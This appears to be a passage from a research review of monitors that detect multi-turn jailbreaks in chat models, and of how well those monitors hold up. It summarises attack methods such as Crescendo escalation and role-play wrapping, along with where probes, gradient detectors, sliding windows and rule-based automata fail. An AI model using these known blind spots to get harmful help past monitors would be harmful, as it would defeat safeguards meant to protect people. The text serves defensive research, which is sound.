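Other studies found that a model can represent a request as harmful even when it goes on to comply. To locate this signal, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, used pairs of questions that differed in one word, such as "bomb" and "cake". They copied hidden states from the harmful question into the run on the harmless one and checked whether the model now refused. Across 40 pairs, copying was best at triggering refusal at the harmful word and, in the middle layers, at the tokens immediately after it. The effect then weakened and only partly recovered at the last token, where many probes read the hidden state.

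Their detector, SALO, scans hidden states across several layers and all tokens of a prompt and keeps the strongest response. The researchers set its threshold to flag 10% of the harmless XSTest questions, which is a high rate for deployment. At that threshold, SALO detected 85% to 100% of attacks for each combination of three attack methods and three models, although its training data included no prompts labeled as jailbreaks.

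The researchers call the pattern a "refusal trajectory", but SALO depends more on finding its peak than on tracking how it changes across positions. On Llama 3.1, a version that looked at each position separately detected 98% of the attacks by AutoDAN, which writes fluent disguised prompts, compared with 100% for the full detector. Averaging over positions instead of taking the maximum reduced detection to zero.

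SALO is well suited to attacks that add text after a harmful request, because later text cannot change the hidden states of earlier tokens and so cannot erase the signal at the harmful word. In gradual escalation, however, the innocuous text comes first and can influence everything after it. The last message may also contain no harmful word, only a short question that refers back to earlier turns. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* includes no multi-turn attacks. It notes that SALO works only if the model recognises the harmful intent, and the Crescendo experiments raise doubt about whether it does.

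In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for each layer on the hidden state at the last token of a prompt, and combined several layers into a detector called Sentinel. When they wrapped harmful prompts in fictional or role-playing language, the models refused 41% less often, but the performance of the middle-layer probes fell by only 6%. Sentinel correctly classified 97.0% of a multi-turn test set without any training on conversations.

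If that result held up, it would be strong evidence that a detector fitted to single prompts can recognise harm spread over several turns. However, the harmless conversations came from one dataset and the attacks from another, so differences in style or format could explain the result. The training data also contrasted sexually explicit image prompts with sentences about pleasant home life, a contrast that has little to do with most misuse.

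In another test in the same paper, Sentinel reached an accuracy of about 84% on a collection of tweets and other texts, but about 84% of the texts were harmful, so flagging every text would have scored about the same. For five of the models, the published precision and recall imply that Sentinel wrongly flagged more than 90% of the harmless texts. Its 97.0% accuracy on conversations does not rule out a similar bias, because accuracy depends on the mix of attacks and harmless conversations. Liu, He and colleagues caution that separable hidden states do not prove that a model understands malicious intent.

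Gradients give a less favourable result. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* tests GradSafe, a detector that pairs the input with the opening of a compliant reply, such as "Sure". GradSafe computes how the model's parameters would have to change to make that opening more likely, then compares the direction of this change with the average direction for unsafe prompts. The paper compares attacks with 2,000 real conversations from WildChat.

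With Llama 3.1 8B, scoring each user message separately and keeping the highest score gave an AUROC of 0.81 on multi-turn attacks written by people. On 149 successful Crescendo attacks, the same method gave 0.50. Scoring three messages at a time lowered the AUROC to 0.31, so these attacks tended to score lower than harmless conversations. With Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was at most 0.59 even on the attacks written by people.

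The users' messages in the successful Crescendo attacks were neutral and formal, while some WildChat users wrote emotionally or about sensitive subjects. The detector also ignored the model's replies, where the harmful content usually appeared. Its failure shows that users' messages alone can be uninformative. Hidden states computed from the full conversation, including the replies, may contain more information.

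### Fitting to whole conversations

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn fits most directly. They ran Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming, which plans an attack before carrying it out, against Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They also used the same attack software to generate harmless conversations for comparison. The training set had 100 pairs of aims, each with one harmful and one harmless aim on the same topic. The test set had 50 harmful and 50 harmless aims, chosen to differ from the training aims.

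At the last token of the user's message, before the model replies, they computed a direction

v = average harmful hidden state − average harmless hidden state

and scored new hidden states by their position along v. They fitted this direction in three ways:

- to the aims as single messages
- to the same messages after several turns of harmless filler
- to the final turns of whole conversations

The direction derived from whole conversations best separated harmful from harmless cases. The filler version did worse, so matching conversation length is not enough to get the same separation. AUROC was lower in early turns and much higher in middle and late turns, especially for Crescendo and ActorAttack. It was highest when the model read the full history and generally fell without it, so the last message alone does not explain the result, although later messages may also be more explicit.

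These findings are in some tension with those from Microsoft. Joining the conversation into one user message barely changed the hidden states in the Microsoft experiment, but it generally lowered AUROC in the later study. The results do not strictly contradict each other, because Husieva and Alvarez used tokens at the end of the user's message, while Bullwinkel and colleagues used tokens from the reply.

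A direction fitted to one kind of attack worked less well on others. The directions for Crescendo and ActorAttack were the most similar, while X-Teaming's was nearly unrelated to either. An operator would therefore need several kinds of attack in the training data and could still miss a new one.

Husieva and Alvarez also computed a direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones, as a rough indicator of refusal. This direction was only weakly aligned with the harmfulness directions. A model may therefore represent a conversation as harmful without becoming more likely to refuse, and a monitor that checks only for signs of refusal could miss the attack. The study is correlational, so it does not show that the model uses either kind of direction to produce its answers.

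In a small pilot with gradients, fitting the reference direction to multi-turn conversations did not improve detection. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* reports an AUROC of 0.751 with the multi-turn direction and 0.781 with the original single-turn one. The pilot had only 20 attacks and 20 harmless conversations, so the difference amounts to 12 of 400 attack-harmless pairs, which is too small to show which direction is better.

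### How the findings could fit together

The studies may conflict less than they appear to. States fitted to single-turn examples could label an escalating conversation safe even when the model's hidden states change in a way another monitor could detect.

Suppose two numbers describe each hidden state. Clustering single-turn examples has produced a Safe centre at (0, 0) and a Harmful centre at (10, 0). An escalating conversation then passes through these invented points:

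| Turn | Hidden state | Nearest centre | Distance to Safe | Distance to Safe − distance to Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | Safe | 2.0 | −6.0 |
| 2 | (3, 4) | Safe | 5.0 | −3.1 |
| 3 | (3, 8) | Safe | 8.5 | −2.1 |
| 4 | (4, 12) | Safe | 12.6 | −0.8 |

A finite-state monitor with these two centres would record Safe four times and never raise an alarm, even though the last point is far from both centres. A monitor that tracks movement would detect that the conversation has left the area where safe examples lie. Clustering that included multi-turn attacks could place a third centre near (4, 12), and the finite-state monitor would then work too.

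The first part of this explanation, that single-turn states mislabel gradual escalation, has reasonable support. Microsoft's probes and GradSafe both failed on Crescendo, and the direction from single turns did worse than the direction from whole conversations. But the results against ActorAttack show that single-turn regions do not always fail.

The evidence that fitting to multi-turn data solves the problem is also fairly good, but only for known kinds of attack. SafeDream, which learned from multi-turn attacks, supports this.

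The evidence that hidden states move toward a harmful region between turns is weaker. *TrajGuard* measured movement only within single replies. The Microsoft experiment suggests that conversation history pulls hidden states toward the harmless region, which would offset some of the drift between turns. A monitor could instead measure the length of the path through hidden-state space, which doesn't require defining a harmful region, but hidden states also move in harmless conversations when the user changes the subject.

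For a finite-state monitor, training data therefore seems to matter more than the number of states. Splitting the Safe group in the example into ten smaller groups would not help if all ten came from safe single-turn text, because the operator would still treat each as safe.

### An experiment that would decide

The dataset of Husieva and Alvarez already has much of what a decisive experiment needs: several models, several kinds of attack, and harmless conversations on matched topics. Researchers would have to add harmless conversations in which users also ask increasingly specific questions, and label the first harmful reply in each attack. They would then record hidden states at every turn, both at the end of the user's message and during the reply, and compare four monitors:

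1. a classifier fitted to single-turn examples, applied to the current hidden state
2. the same classifier fitted to multi-turn examples
3. a monitor that also receives the changes in hidden state from turn to turn
4. a text classifier that rereads the whole conversation

The monitors should have similar amounts of training data, and the test should include a kind of attack that none of them was trained on. The test should use only hidden states from before the first harmful reply, since a monitor that recognises the harm afterwards gives no early warning. About 200 attacks and 200 harmless conversations would be enough to measure an AUROC near 0.8 to within about 0.04. With 20 of each, the margin would be about 0.14.

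If the second monitor beats the first, single-turn fitting is the problem. Tracking movement, whether with a running score or with transitions between states, is justified only if the third monitor beats the second. If the second and third work only on familiar attacks, operators will have to keep collecting new attacks. If the text classifier matches all three monitors, using hidden states may still save computation, but it would add no information about gradual escalation beyond what is in the text.

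## How much of the conversation must a monitor remember?

A monitor that tracks a conversation must keep some information from one turn to the next. A finite-state monitor keeps only its current state, so once two conversations reach the same state, it gives the same verdicts on the same later turns, however differently the conversations began.

For example, if the monitor with the states Calm, Watch and Alarm stays in Watch after an ordinary turn, it treats a user who asked one sensitive question forty turns ago the same as a user who has just asked one. An operator who wants to be more lenient with the first user needs more states.

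### How many states a rule needs

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957, gives the exact number of states a monitor needs to follow a given rule. Two conversation histories belong to the same class if every possible continuation leads to the same verdict for both. The smallest automaton that follows the rule has one state for each class. If there are infinitely many classes, no finite automaton can follow the rule.

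Suppose a monitor raises a permanent alarm at the fifth sensitive turn. A history with two sensitive turns and a history with four belong to different classes, because one more sensitive turn brings the counts to three and five, and only five triggers the alarm. The same argument separates any two counts from zero to five, so the automaton needs six states. In general, counting sensitive turns up to n takes n + 1 states.

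A monitor that tracks which pieces of information a user has received may need far more states. Suppose a harmful process has ten pieces, each with ordinary uses, and the alarm should go off when the user has all ten. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible collections, and the monitor needs a separate state for each. To see why, suppose Ann has a piece that Ben lacks, and both then receive every piece Ann is missing. Ann now has all ten and Ben does not, so the alarm should go off only for Ann. The monitor can get this right only if it was in different states for Ann and Ben before they received those pieces.

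If any three pieces are enough for an alarm, the number of states falls to 57: one for no pieces, 10 for one piece, 45 for two, and one for the alarm. A monitor that only counted answers would need even fewer states, but it would raise an alarm for a user who asked about the same piece three times.

A machine with 1,024 states needs only ten bits of memory, one per piece. The number of states becomes a problem when a person has to read the transition table or estimate its probabilities from data. A Markov chain with 32 states, ReGA's default, has 32 contexts if the next state depends only on the current one. If it depends on the last three, there are 32^3 = 32,768 contexts, each with its own 32 probabilities. If each step is a turn, a ten-turn conversation contains seven transitions with a full three-turn context. Averaging 100 observations per context would take about 470,000 such conversations,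 compared with about 360 when only the current state is used.

A sliding window keeps only the last few turns. If each turn is either ordinary or sensitive, a window of 24 turns can distinguish about 16.8 million histories, but it cannot detect two sensitive turns that are thirty turns apart, which the three-state monitor can. Albrethsen and colleagues object to sliding windows because an attacker can spread the attack over more turns than the window holds. The same objection applies to Zscaler's hierarchical detector, which keeps only the latest 24 messages.

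### A running score as a nine-state machine

A running score becomes a finite-state machine when the operator rounds it. Suppose the score starts at zero, cannot fall below zero, moves in steps of 0.5, and triggers a permanent alarm at 4. It has eight possible values below the alarm, from 0 to 3.5, and the alarm is the ninth state.

The drifting conversation from the CUSUM example shows how little rounding can matter. Here the alarm threshold is 4 instead of 3, and a seventh turn repeats the risk score of the sixth:

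| Turn | Exact change | Exact score | Rounded change | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.81 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +0.54 | 0.54 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | +0.98 | 1.52 | +1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | +0.98 | 2.50 | +1 | 2.5 |
| 6 | +1.19 | 3.69 | +1 | 3.5 |
| 7 | +1.19 | 4.88 | +1 | Alarm |

Both versions raise the alarm at turn 7. But rounding erases very small increases. If every turn has a risk score of 0.23, just above the baseline of 0.2, the exact score rises by 0.18 per turn and reaches 4 at turn 23. The nine-state machine rounds each rise to zero and never raises the alarm. With steps of 0.1, it would have 41 states and raise the alarm at turn 20.

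An operator can also forecast from the rounded score by counting how often conversations move between its values. Eight states with nine possible destinations give 72 probabilities, and 1,000 ten-turn conversations would average 125 moves per probability. Forecasting therefore doesn't require named states. However, an operator can't see what the user is doing from a score of 2.5, as they could from the state "detail-seeking" in the earlier four-state chain.

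Even DeepContext is a finite-state machine. Its memory is 6,144 numbers. If each number takes 16 bits, the precision listed for its training, the memory has at most 2^98,304 states, or about 10^29,592. The dispute over whether to use discrete states or running scores is therefore about which states to keep and how finely to divide them. A few named states are easier to read and to forecast from, while a finer score preserves small differences that may add up.

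The operator also has to decide how long old evidence should count. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety Does Not Compose* that, for autonomous agents, a warning stops affecting a decaying risk score after a fixed number of steps without new warnings. A score that never decays retains the warning but can also block ordinary work.

### A language model as a finite Markov chain

Albrethsen and colleagues argue that per-turn filters rely on a false Markov assumption, that the current turn contains enough information to judge safety. It often doesn't, but whether a process has the Markov property depends on what counts as its state. If the state includes the whole conversation so far, the property holds because no earlier turn is left out.

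Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, prove a formal version of this. They take the text in the model's context as the state. Each new token leads to a new state, and once the context is full, the oldest token drops out. With a vocabulary of T tokens and a context of at most K, the number of states is

T + T² + ... + T^K

which is finite. For a toy model that reads only zeros and ones and has a context of three, this gives 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. Zekri and colleagues trained such a model and filled in its 14-by-14 transition table by giving it each of the 14 sequences.

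For GPT-3, the table would have about 10^9,632 possible transitions, while the model's training text had about 5 × 10^11 tokens. Nobody could store such a table. The chain also describes only text that the model writes by itself. In a conversation, the user writes some of the text, so a forecast would need a model of the user too.

The theorem therefore does not show that a small chain can describe a conversation. *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (Kao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) builds on it to study refusals, but its worked examples have only two or three states. In one, which uses invented numbers, repeated training updates raise the probability of staying in a refusal state from 0.7 to almost 1. The theory also assumes that a model never leaves a refusal once it has started one. This may be reasonable within a single reply, but not across turns, since Simhi and colleagues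 found that models answered about 10% of the time right after refusing.

### Small automata with history in their input

*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) monitors conversations with very small automata over turns. At each turn, text-matching software checks 15 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the user pursues a harmful aim, whether the user asks the model to continue, and whether the reply gives concrete steps or refuses. Ten hand-written rules define the forbidden patterns. Four concern a single turn and need two states each, while the other six concern two consecutive turns and need three states each.

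One rule flags a conversation when the user states a harmful aim in one turn and, in the next, asks to continue and receives substantive help. Its automaton stays in Start until the user states a harmful aim, then moves to Pending. If the next turn completes the pattern, it moves to Violation and stays there. If the next turn only restates the aim, it remains in Pending. Any other turn returns it to Start, so one unrelated turn erases the record of the harmful aim.

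Before any alarm, the four single-turn automata are in their start states and the other six are each in one of two states. The ten automata together have at most 2^6 = 64 combinations of states, plus the alarm. Longer memory comes from two of the 15 statements, which record whether the current context concerns a harmful aim and whether the user is referring to an aim from an earlier turn. The software that fills in these statements has to keep track of earlier turns. SpecGuard therefore uses more of the conversation than its small number of states can store.

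Li and colleagues measured what the two-turn rules add, using the same 15 statements throughout:

| Test set | F1, single-turn rules | F1, all ten rules | Extra harmful conversations caught | Extra false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 0.975 | 0.981 | 25 | 1 |
| SafeDialBench, English | 0.899 | 0.942 | 172 | 14 |
| SafeMTData | 0.877 | 0.939 | 184 | 5 |

Looking back one turn clearly helps on two of the three test sets, with few additional false alarms. But the single-turn rules may already use the statements about history, so the comparison doesn't measure the value of memory as a whole. The conversations also average about five turns, so they are a weak test of long memory.

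SpecGuard's clearest advantage is readability. Every alarm comes with the rule, turns and passages that triggered it, so an operator can check the decision and change the rule. Its weak point is text matching, because a harmful request worded in a way that no matcher recognises never reaches the automata.

### Evidence that more history helps, or doesn't

According to *SoK* (2026), a review of multi-turn attacks, the way an attacker organises harmful intent determines whether a monitor must observe one turn, a whole session or several sessions to detect it. This supports the view that the current turn is not always enough.

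*NEXUS* (2026), a safety system for agents that use tools, detected all 95 unsafe turns that depended on earlier steps when it had memory of the session, and none of them when it didn't. With memory, it also raised no false alarms in 25 harmless sessions, though with so few sessions the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 14%. The researchers wrote the sessions themselves to test this failure, so the result shows that memory can fix it, but not how often real attacks exploit it.

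Simply adding more text can make a detector worse. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* varied how many consecutive user messages the GradSafe detector scored together, keeping the highest score from each conversation. The table gives the AUROC against real harmless conversations:

| Messages scored together | Llama 3.1 8B, attacks written by people | Llama 3.1 8B, successful Crescendo attacks | Qwen2.5-7B, attacks written by people |
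|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

On Llama, scoring single messages worked best overall. Even in conversations with at least seven user messages, scoring one or two messages at a time gave an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.74 for the full history. The paper attributes this to harmless text diluting the signal from the few telling messages. On Qwen, the full history worked best, although every setting performed close to chance.

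These results do not show that a monitor can do without memory, because even the single-message version keeps the highest score so far from turn to turn. GradSafe's reference direction also comes from single prompts, and the detector's input did not include the model's replies. A detector trained on whole conversations might use the same history much better, as Zscaler's did.

*Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026) found that about half of the query history was enough, on average, to recover an attack's progress. This is compatible with the argument that the current turn is not enough, since half of a conversation is usually more than one turn. But it doesn't mean that a monitor can safely discard the other half, because an early question that contributes nothing to the final answer may still reveal what the user wants. The average also hides the attacks that depend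 on their whole history, which a monitor with a short memory would miss.

### Training TurnGate with shorter reward windows

The same paper tested how far ahead a monitor's training needs to look. The test used TurnGate, the monitor that tries to block the reply that would complete the harm. In its reinforcement learning stage, TurnGate earns a reward for each decision to pass or block a reply. The original method trains each decision on its own reward plus the rewards from all later turns. Wei and colleagues limited this to K later turns:

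training signal at turn i = r_i + r_(i+1) + ... + r_(i+K)

where r_i is the reward at turn i, and the sum stops at the end of the conversation. In a five-turn conversation, the original method trains the decision at turn 1 on all five rewards. With K = 1 it uses the first two, and with K = 0 only the first.

The researchers trained versions with K from 0 to 6 and one with the full sum, all starting from the same partly trained monitor and using the same data and rewards. When every version blocked at a score of 0.5, longer windows generally gave better results. When they instead chose a threshold for each version on separate validation data, the differences almost disappeared. An F1 score that accounts for the timing of blocks had a standard deviation of only 0.16% across the windows, and K = 0 did nearly as well as the full sum.

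The longer windows had therefore mainly shifted the monitor's scores relative to the fixed threshold, without making it much better at identifying when to block. In other comparisons between monitors with different memories, an apparent benefit of more history may disappear once each monitor has a suitable threshold.

The result suggests that operators can train a monitor more simply than with TurnGate's original method. But it does not show that the monitor can read less of the conversation, because every version received the same dialogue. Even with K = 0, the rewards also depend on the history, since the correct turn to block is the one at which everything the user has received so far becomes sufficient for harm. Testing how much the monitor must remember would require shortening the dialogue it reads, then retraining it and choosing a new threshold for each length.

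## Do the results hold under controls and on real traffic?

Choosing suitable thresholds removed most of the apparent benefit of TurnGate's longer reward windows. Other good results in this field are similarly fragile. A monitor can do well on a benchmark because the attacks differ from the other conversations in length or source, and then fail on conversations with real users.

### An AUROC of 0.991 that came from length

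Ozmen and Majumdar tested whether the path of a conversation through embedding space can be used to predict how an attack will end. They generated 7,525 Crescendo attacks against four models, using one language model as the attacker and another as the judge. Each attack ended when the judge found that a reply had achieved the attack's harmful aim, or after eight turns. Of these attacks, 69.6% succeeded.

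The researchers described each path with features such as its total length, the distance between its first and last points, and the longest steady decline in any one coordinate. Two simple classifiers used these features to predict which attacks had succeeded and reached an AUROC of 0.991.

Almost all of this came from the number of turns. Failed attacks always ran for the full eight turns, while successful ones lasted 3.3 on average. Leaving the number of turns out of the features made no difference, because the path gets longer with every message, so its length gave the same information. A live monitor can't use the final number of turns, because at turn 3 there is no way to tell whether the conversation is about to end or will continue to turn 8.

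To remove the effect of length, Ozmen and Majumdar cut each conversation to its first six turns, which left 2,926 conversations. AUROC fell to between 0.653 and 0.700, depending on the classifier and the text encoder. A word-count encoder did about as well as a large embedding model.

The 2,926 attacks include practically all the failed attacks but only the successful ones that took at least six turns, which are about one in eight of all successes (about 640 of 5,240). This result therefore doesn't show whether a monitor could have predicted the typical successful attack, which was over by turn 3 or 4.

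Ozmen and Majumdar also estimate how much of the original result was due to length. If a classifier's scores are normally distributed in both groups with the same spread, and the averages are d standard deviations apart, then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.991 corresponds to d = 3.35, and 0.700 to d = 0.74. If length and shape contribute independently, their squared distances add up, so length accounts for 1 − 0.74² / 3.35², or about 95%. This is a rough figure, because the two AUROCs come from different sets of conversations and the length of failed attacks does not vary at all.

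### Predictions from the first few turns

The researchers then shortened the conversations further and retrained the classifiers each time. The table gives the AUROC with the word-count encoder, and for the safety classifier Llama Guard 4 on the same text:

| Turns read | Logistic regression | Decision trees | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.697 | 0.682 | 0.575 |
| 5 | 0.668 | 0.659 | 0.522 |
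| 4 | 0.648 | 0.622 | 0.494 |
| 3 | 0.630 | 0.651 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.609 | 0.586 | 0.488 |

After only two turns, then, the path weakly predicts the outcome. Ozmen and Majumdar conclude that a monitor could use it to flag attacks in progress, and that content filters do no better than chance at that stage. But every conversation in the test is an attack, so a filter that recognised all of them equally well would also score 0.5. The table doesn't show that Llama Guard misses attacks in their early turns, or that a monitor could use the path to tell an attacker from a harmless user.

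The classifiers may also have learned to recognise which model was under attack. Attack success rates ranged from 48% against one model to 81% against another, and models' writing styles differ from the first reply onward. Testing the classifiers separately on the attacks against each model would rule this out.

### Five measures of movement between hidden states

Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, compared attacks with harmless conversations using hidden states instead of text embeddings. The idea is that an attacker has to build trust, change direction and then escalate. Each step moves the model's hidden state, so its path is longer than in a harmless conversation. Kulkarni calls this "adversarial restlessness".

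After each user message, the monitor reads the hidden state v_t at the last token, at a layer in the middle or later part of the network. It then computes five numbers:

- the size of the latest move, from v_(t−1) to v_t
- the cosine similarity of v_(t−1) and v_t, which is 1 if they point in the same direction
- the total length of the path so far
- the size of the latest move minus the size of the one before
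- the average size of all moves so far

If the first three moves have sizes 3, 5 and 4, the latest move is 4, the path length is 12, the change is −1 and the average is 4. A classifier made of 300 decision trees takes these four numbers and the hidden state as input. The monitor flags the conversation if the estimated probability of an attack exceeds 0.5 at any turn.

The first test used 597 attacks and 200 harmless conversations, all written by a language model. The harmless ones covered similar subjects, such as securing a power grid. A classifier using the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B caught 76.2% of the attacks without the five numbers. With them, it caught 93.8% and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the harmless conversations. Monitors for three other models performed about as well.

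This is some of the most direct evidence that tracking movement improves detection over reading the current hidden state alone. However, conversation length may explain part of the gain. Kulkarni removed the turn number from the inputs, and detection improved by 1.2 percentage points. But the path length still grows with every turn, as it did in the experiments with text embeddings, and it was among the most important inputs for every model. Comparing attacks and harmless conversations at the same turn would show how much of the gain remains.

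Most alarms also came too late to serve as warnings, with only 22% to 26% of attacks flagged before the first openly adversarial turn. In a separate set of attacks, where the user steered the conversation for an average of 6.7 turns rather than 1.9, the monitors flagged 66% to 83% before that point, with an average lead of 1.25 to 1.64 turns. Slower escalation gave the monitors more time to detect attacks, at least in generated conversations.

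### From generated conversations to real ones

Kulkarni then applied the monitor to LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Trained only on generated conversations, the monitor wrongly flagged 99.1% of the harmless real ones.

Adding 1,200 real conversations and 300 attacks from SafeDialBench to the training data greatly reduced the false alarms. On a mixed test set, the best monitor, for Qwen 2.5 32B, caught 89.4% of attacks with a false positive rate of 2.4%. The results by source are less encouraging:

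| Source of test conversations | Attacks | Caught | Harmless | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 597 | 95.5% | 200 | 2.0% |
| SafeDialBench | 200 | 100% | none | – |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 166 | 55.3% | 634 | 5.4% |

On real conversations, the monitor missed almost half of the attacks. The false positive rates by source imply an overall rate of about 4.6%, which is hard to reconcile with the reported 2.4%.

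The perfect result on SafeDialBench is doubtful too. When Kulkarni left SafeDialBench out of training, the monitors caught none of its attacks. It contains no harmless conversations, so a monitor trained on it can catch every attack by recognising the  style of the source. SafeDream's topic-matched harmless conversations reduced a similar problem.

Even the real conversations are a poor test of gradual escalation. Kulkarni counted a turn as adversarial if OpenAI's moderation system had flagged that message, so a per-turn filter had already caught every attack in the data. On average, the first flagged message came about a quarter of the way through the conversation. A conversation that escalated without triggering the filter would be labeled harmless, and catching it would count as a false positive for the monitor.

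In real conversations of more than 20 turns, detection fell to between 31% and 42%, depending on the model. Kulkarni suggests that long harmless conversations also accumulate movement, which makes attacks stand out less. On mixed data, a detector that used only the five numbers and not the hidden state caught 87% to 93% of attacks but wrongly flagged 57% to 74% of harmless conversations, so long paths are common in both.

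### Labels and transfer between models

In the generated conversations, every turn has one of three labels: benign, pivoting (steering toward a harmful request without making one) or adversarial. Kulkarni compared these with a single label for the whole conversation:

| Labels | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Three phases, one label per turn | 96–98% | 0.5–2% |
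| Attack or harmless, one label per conversation | 100% | 50–59% |

When each conversation gets a single label, an attack's ordinary opening questions count as adversarial, so the monitor learns to flag ordinary questions. Shen and colleagues saw the same effect in TurnGate's training data, where conversation-level labels led to early blocks. Kulkarni concludes that the three phases are essential. But the comparison changes both the number of labels and whether they apply to turns or conversations, so labelling each turn as benign or adversarial might work nearly as well.

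Three-phase labels are also hard to get for real traffic. When three language models independently relabelled a sample of the generated conversations, their labels matched the originals least often on the pivoting turns, at 65% to 86%.

Each chat model needs its own monitor. Kulkarni trained monitors on the five numbers from one model and tested them on another, where they had an average F1 of 50.4%, compared with 62.7% to 73.1% for monitors tested on the model they were trained on. Retraining takes less than 30 seconds once the operator has stored the hidden states, but updating the chat model changes those states, so the operator has to record new ones.

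### How many alarms are right

Attacks made up more than half of Kulkarni's mixed test set but are probably rare in real traffic. If one conversation in 1,000 is misuse, a million conversations contain 1,000 cases of misuse and 999,000 harmless conversations. A monitor with the reported rates would catch 89.4% of the misuse, or 894 cases, and wrongly flag 2.4% of the harmless conversations, or 23,976. Only 894 of the 24,870 alarms, or 3.6%, would be correct.

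In general, if p is the share of misuse, r the share of misuse that the monitor catches and f the false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are right = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

The result depends heavily on p:

| Share of conversations that are misuse | Alarms that are right, with r = 89.4% and f = 2.4% | Alarms that are right, with r = 55.3% and f = 5.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 54%, as in the test set | 97.7% | 92.2% |
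| 1 in 100 | 27.3% | 9.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.6% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The last column uses the rates on real conversations. The monitor's AUROC would be the same in every row, so an operator can't tell from a high AUROC whether the alarms will be usable. F1 does change with the share of misuse, but a benchmark's F1 applies only to its own mix of conversations.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports how many attacks a monitor catches at a fixed false positive rate of up to 10%. A 10% rate is still too high for most services. If one conversation in 1,000 is misuse, even a monitor that caught every attack at that rate would be right in only about 1% of its alarms.

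Their benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents also checks the timing of alarms, counting an alarm only if it comes between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. On tasks that a user had split into harmless-looking requests, some monitors distinguished harmful transcripts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.95, but all 17 versions tested were poor at raising the alarm within that period.

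If one conversation in 1,000 is misuse, a monitor that catches 89.4% of attacks needs a false positive rate of about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be right. Such rates may be achievable, since Anthropic's final system refused about 0.05% of real queries, although that figure is per query, not per conversation. They are hard to verify on a small benchmark, because showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.09% would take about 3,300 harmless conversations even if the monitor raised no false alarms, and Kulkarni's test set has 834.

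A second check can make a weak first alarm useful. Suppose a slower classifier reviews the 24,870 flagged conversations, confirming 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirming 1% of the harmless ones. About 805 real cases and 240 harmless ones remain, so 77% of the final alarms are right. This assumes the two classifiers' mistakes are independent, but both would probably wrongly flag the same harmless conversations about sensitive subjects.

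### Setting the threshold with Conf-Guard

An operator also has to choose a threshold. *Conf-Guard* calculates it from examples, based on the share of attacks the operator wants to stop in time. It can use any score that changes during a conversation, including a running score, a Markov chain's forecast or a distance between hidden states.

The procedure is easiest to follow if higher scores mean more risk, although the paper's own scores run the other way:

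1. The operator collects n attack conversations and marks the first harmful reply in each.
2. For each attack, the operator finds the highest score up to and including the turn with that reply. Any threshold at or below this peak would have stopped the attack in time, because the system scores each reply before showing it.
3. The operator sorts the peaks from highest to lowest. If γ is the share of attacks to stop, the threshold is the peak at position (n + 1) × γ, rounded up.

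Suppose nine attacks have peaks of 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.74, 0.66, 0.59, 0.42 and 0.15, and the operator wants to stop 80% of attacks. Since (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, the threshold is the eighth-highest peak, 0.42. A tenth attack from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth. It gets through only if its peak is below 0.42, which would rank it ninth or tenth. The chance of this is 2 in 10, so the system stops at least 80% of new attacks on average.

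The argument works for any score, even a useless one, and the guarantee doesn't cover false refusals. If the scores were random numbers, the procedure would still stop 80% of attacks, but it would also halt most harmless conversations.

A few examples are enough for a modest target. With 15 attacks, the target can be as high as 15/16, or about 94%. A higher target would require a 16th attack, so the system would have to halt every conversation. A small sample also makes the outcome less predictable. With a target of 90%, the share of attacks stopped varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points for 60 attacks and 1.5 points for 416. The guarantee applies to the average over many samples, so an operator with only one sample may stop a smaller share of attacks than the target.

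### False refusals with generated and human attacks

The researchers combined the output of existing safety classifiers with a second score, which measures how far a turn's embedding lies from the nearest harmless examples. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded when the researchers set the threshold to halt a given share of harmless conversations. In all three tests, the chat model was instructed to comply with harmful requests, so the results mainly reflect how well the monitor works.

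| Test conversations | 1% of harmless halted | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks and harmless chats generated with GPT models | 6% | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Attacks and harmless chats generated with Gemini models | 23% | 13% | 11% | 10% |
| Attacks written by people, harmless chats from WildChat | 75% | 47% | 36% | 19% |

On generated conversations, the system stops most attacks while rarely interrupting harmless users. It stops only about half of the attacks written by people when it halts 5% of real harmless chats, and it has to halt 15% to stop about four fifths. At that setting, if one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, about one in 190 of the halted conversations would be an attack.

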